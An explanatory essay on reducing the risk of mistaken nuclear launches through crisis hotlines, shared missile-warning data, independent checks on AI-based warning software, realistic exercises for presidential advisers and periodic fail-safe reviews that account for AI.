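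Nobody can give advance notice of an accident such as India's missile launch in 2022, so the country responsible needs a hotline to explain it quickly. A call between presidents may come too late, since connecting a president to his or her own advisers can take five minutes. A direct link between warning centres would be faster, although a caller might be lying.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. An agreement on AI incidents would not necessarily cover a research rocket or a failed circuit. The channel would help with missile warnings only if its rules covered them and its staff could answer within minutes.

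Shared warning data would let officers check an explanation against another country's sensors. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but they never built it. Chambers and colleagues still list help with Russian missile warning as a way to reduce false alarms. American satellite data could have filled gaps in Russia's coverage in 1995. Russian officers would have less reason to trust American data if the United States were the suspected attacker. Sharing would therefore help most with launches by other countries and with alarms in calm times.

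### Giving reviewers better evidence

The best historical evidence for giving reviewers an independent source comes from June 1980, when duty officers checked warnings against direct sensor feeds. Duty officers could use such feeds again to check AI-based warning software, provided that software does not also process the feeds.

A president would have no time to study raw data and would need a short summary that includes the reason for any doubt, such as "satellites report five missiles; radar cannot detect them for another four minutes". Chambers and colleagues support visual displays for the president, but caution that the data must be reliable and current and the display must work wherever the president is. They did not measure whether such displays improve decisions.

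They expect more benefit from what they call pre-tactical warning, meaning intelligence that an enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons. It could allow advisers to meet hours or days before a launch. They think false reports would do limited harm because the intelligence would prompt planning, not an attack. That holds only if officers keep the intelligence separate from sensor reports, and by Blair's account NORAD did not.

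Early precautions should also be difficult to mistake for an attack, but that is hard to achieve when they involve bombers or submarines. Chambers and colleagues recommend practising how to protect these forces in a crisis. Practising openly in calm times might help an opponent recognise these measures later, although a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders in 1983.

### Rehearsals and fail-safe reviews

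Chambers and colleagues concluded that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least cost. Military staff practise regularly, but most senior officials who would advise a president have had little exposure to nuclear decisions. They suggest a crisis handbook that sets out who does what and which information each decision needs. They also suggest yearly exercises, in which a former elected official could play the president if the real one was unavailable.

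The evidence for these ideas is expert judgment, not measured effects. The study also identifies some risks. An official who has attended only one exercise may rely too much on that experience in a real crisis, and leaks about poor performance could embarrass the government.

The content of the exercises matters as much as how often people attend. If every warning in an exercise turns out to be a real attack, participants mainly practise retaliating. Some exercises should include a late radar report, two displays with a shared fault, or an alarm that nobody can explain before the deadline. These could give participants practice in saying that they don't know, and presidents practice in waiting for more information.

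A fail-safe review looks for faults before an alarm exposes them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of the risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Isabelle Williams, who directs work there, wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that cover AI. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

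The repairs of 1980 show what such a review could accomplish. It could have found NORAD's blank attack messages and weak checks on outgoing data before the circuit failed. But a review can miss faults, and it needs records of smaller errors, which NORAD lacked before June 1980. According to MeriTalk, the House's 2026 defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. That programme could give future reviewers such records.
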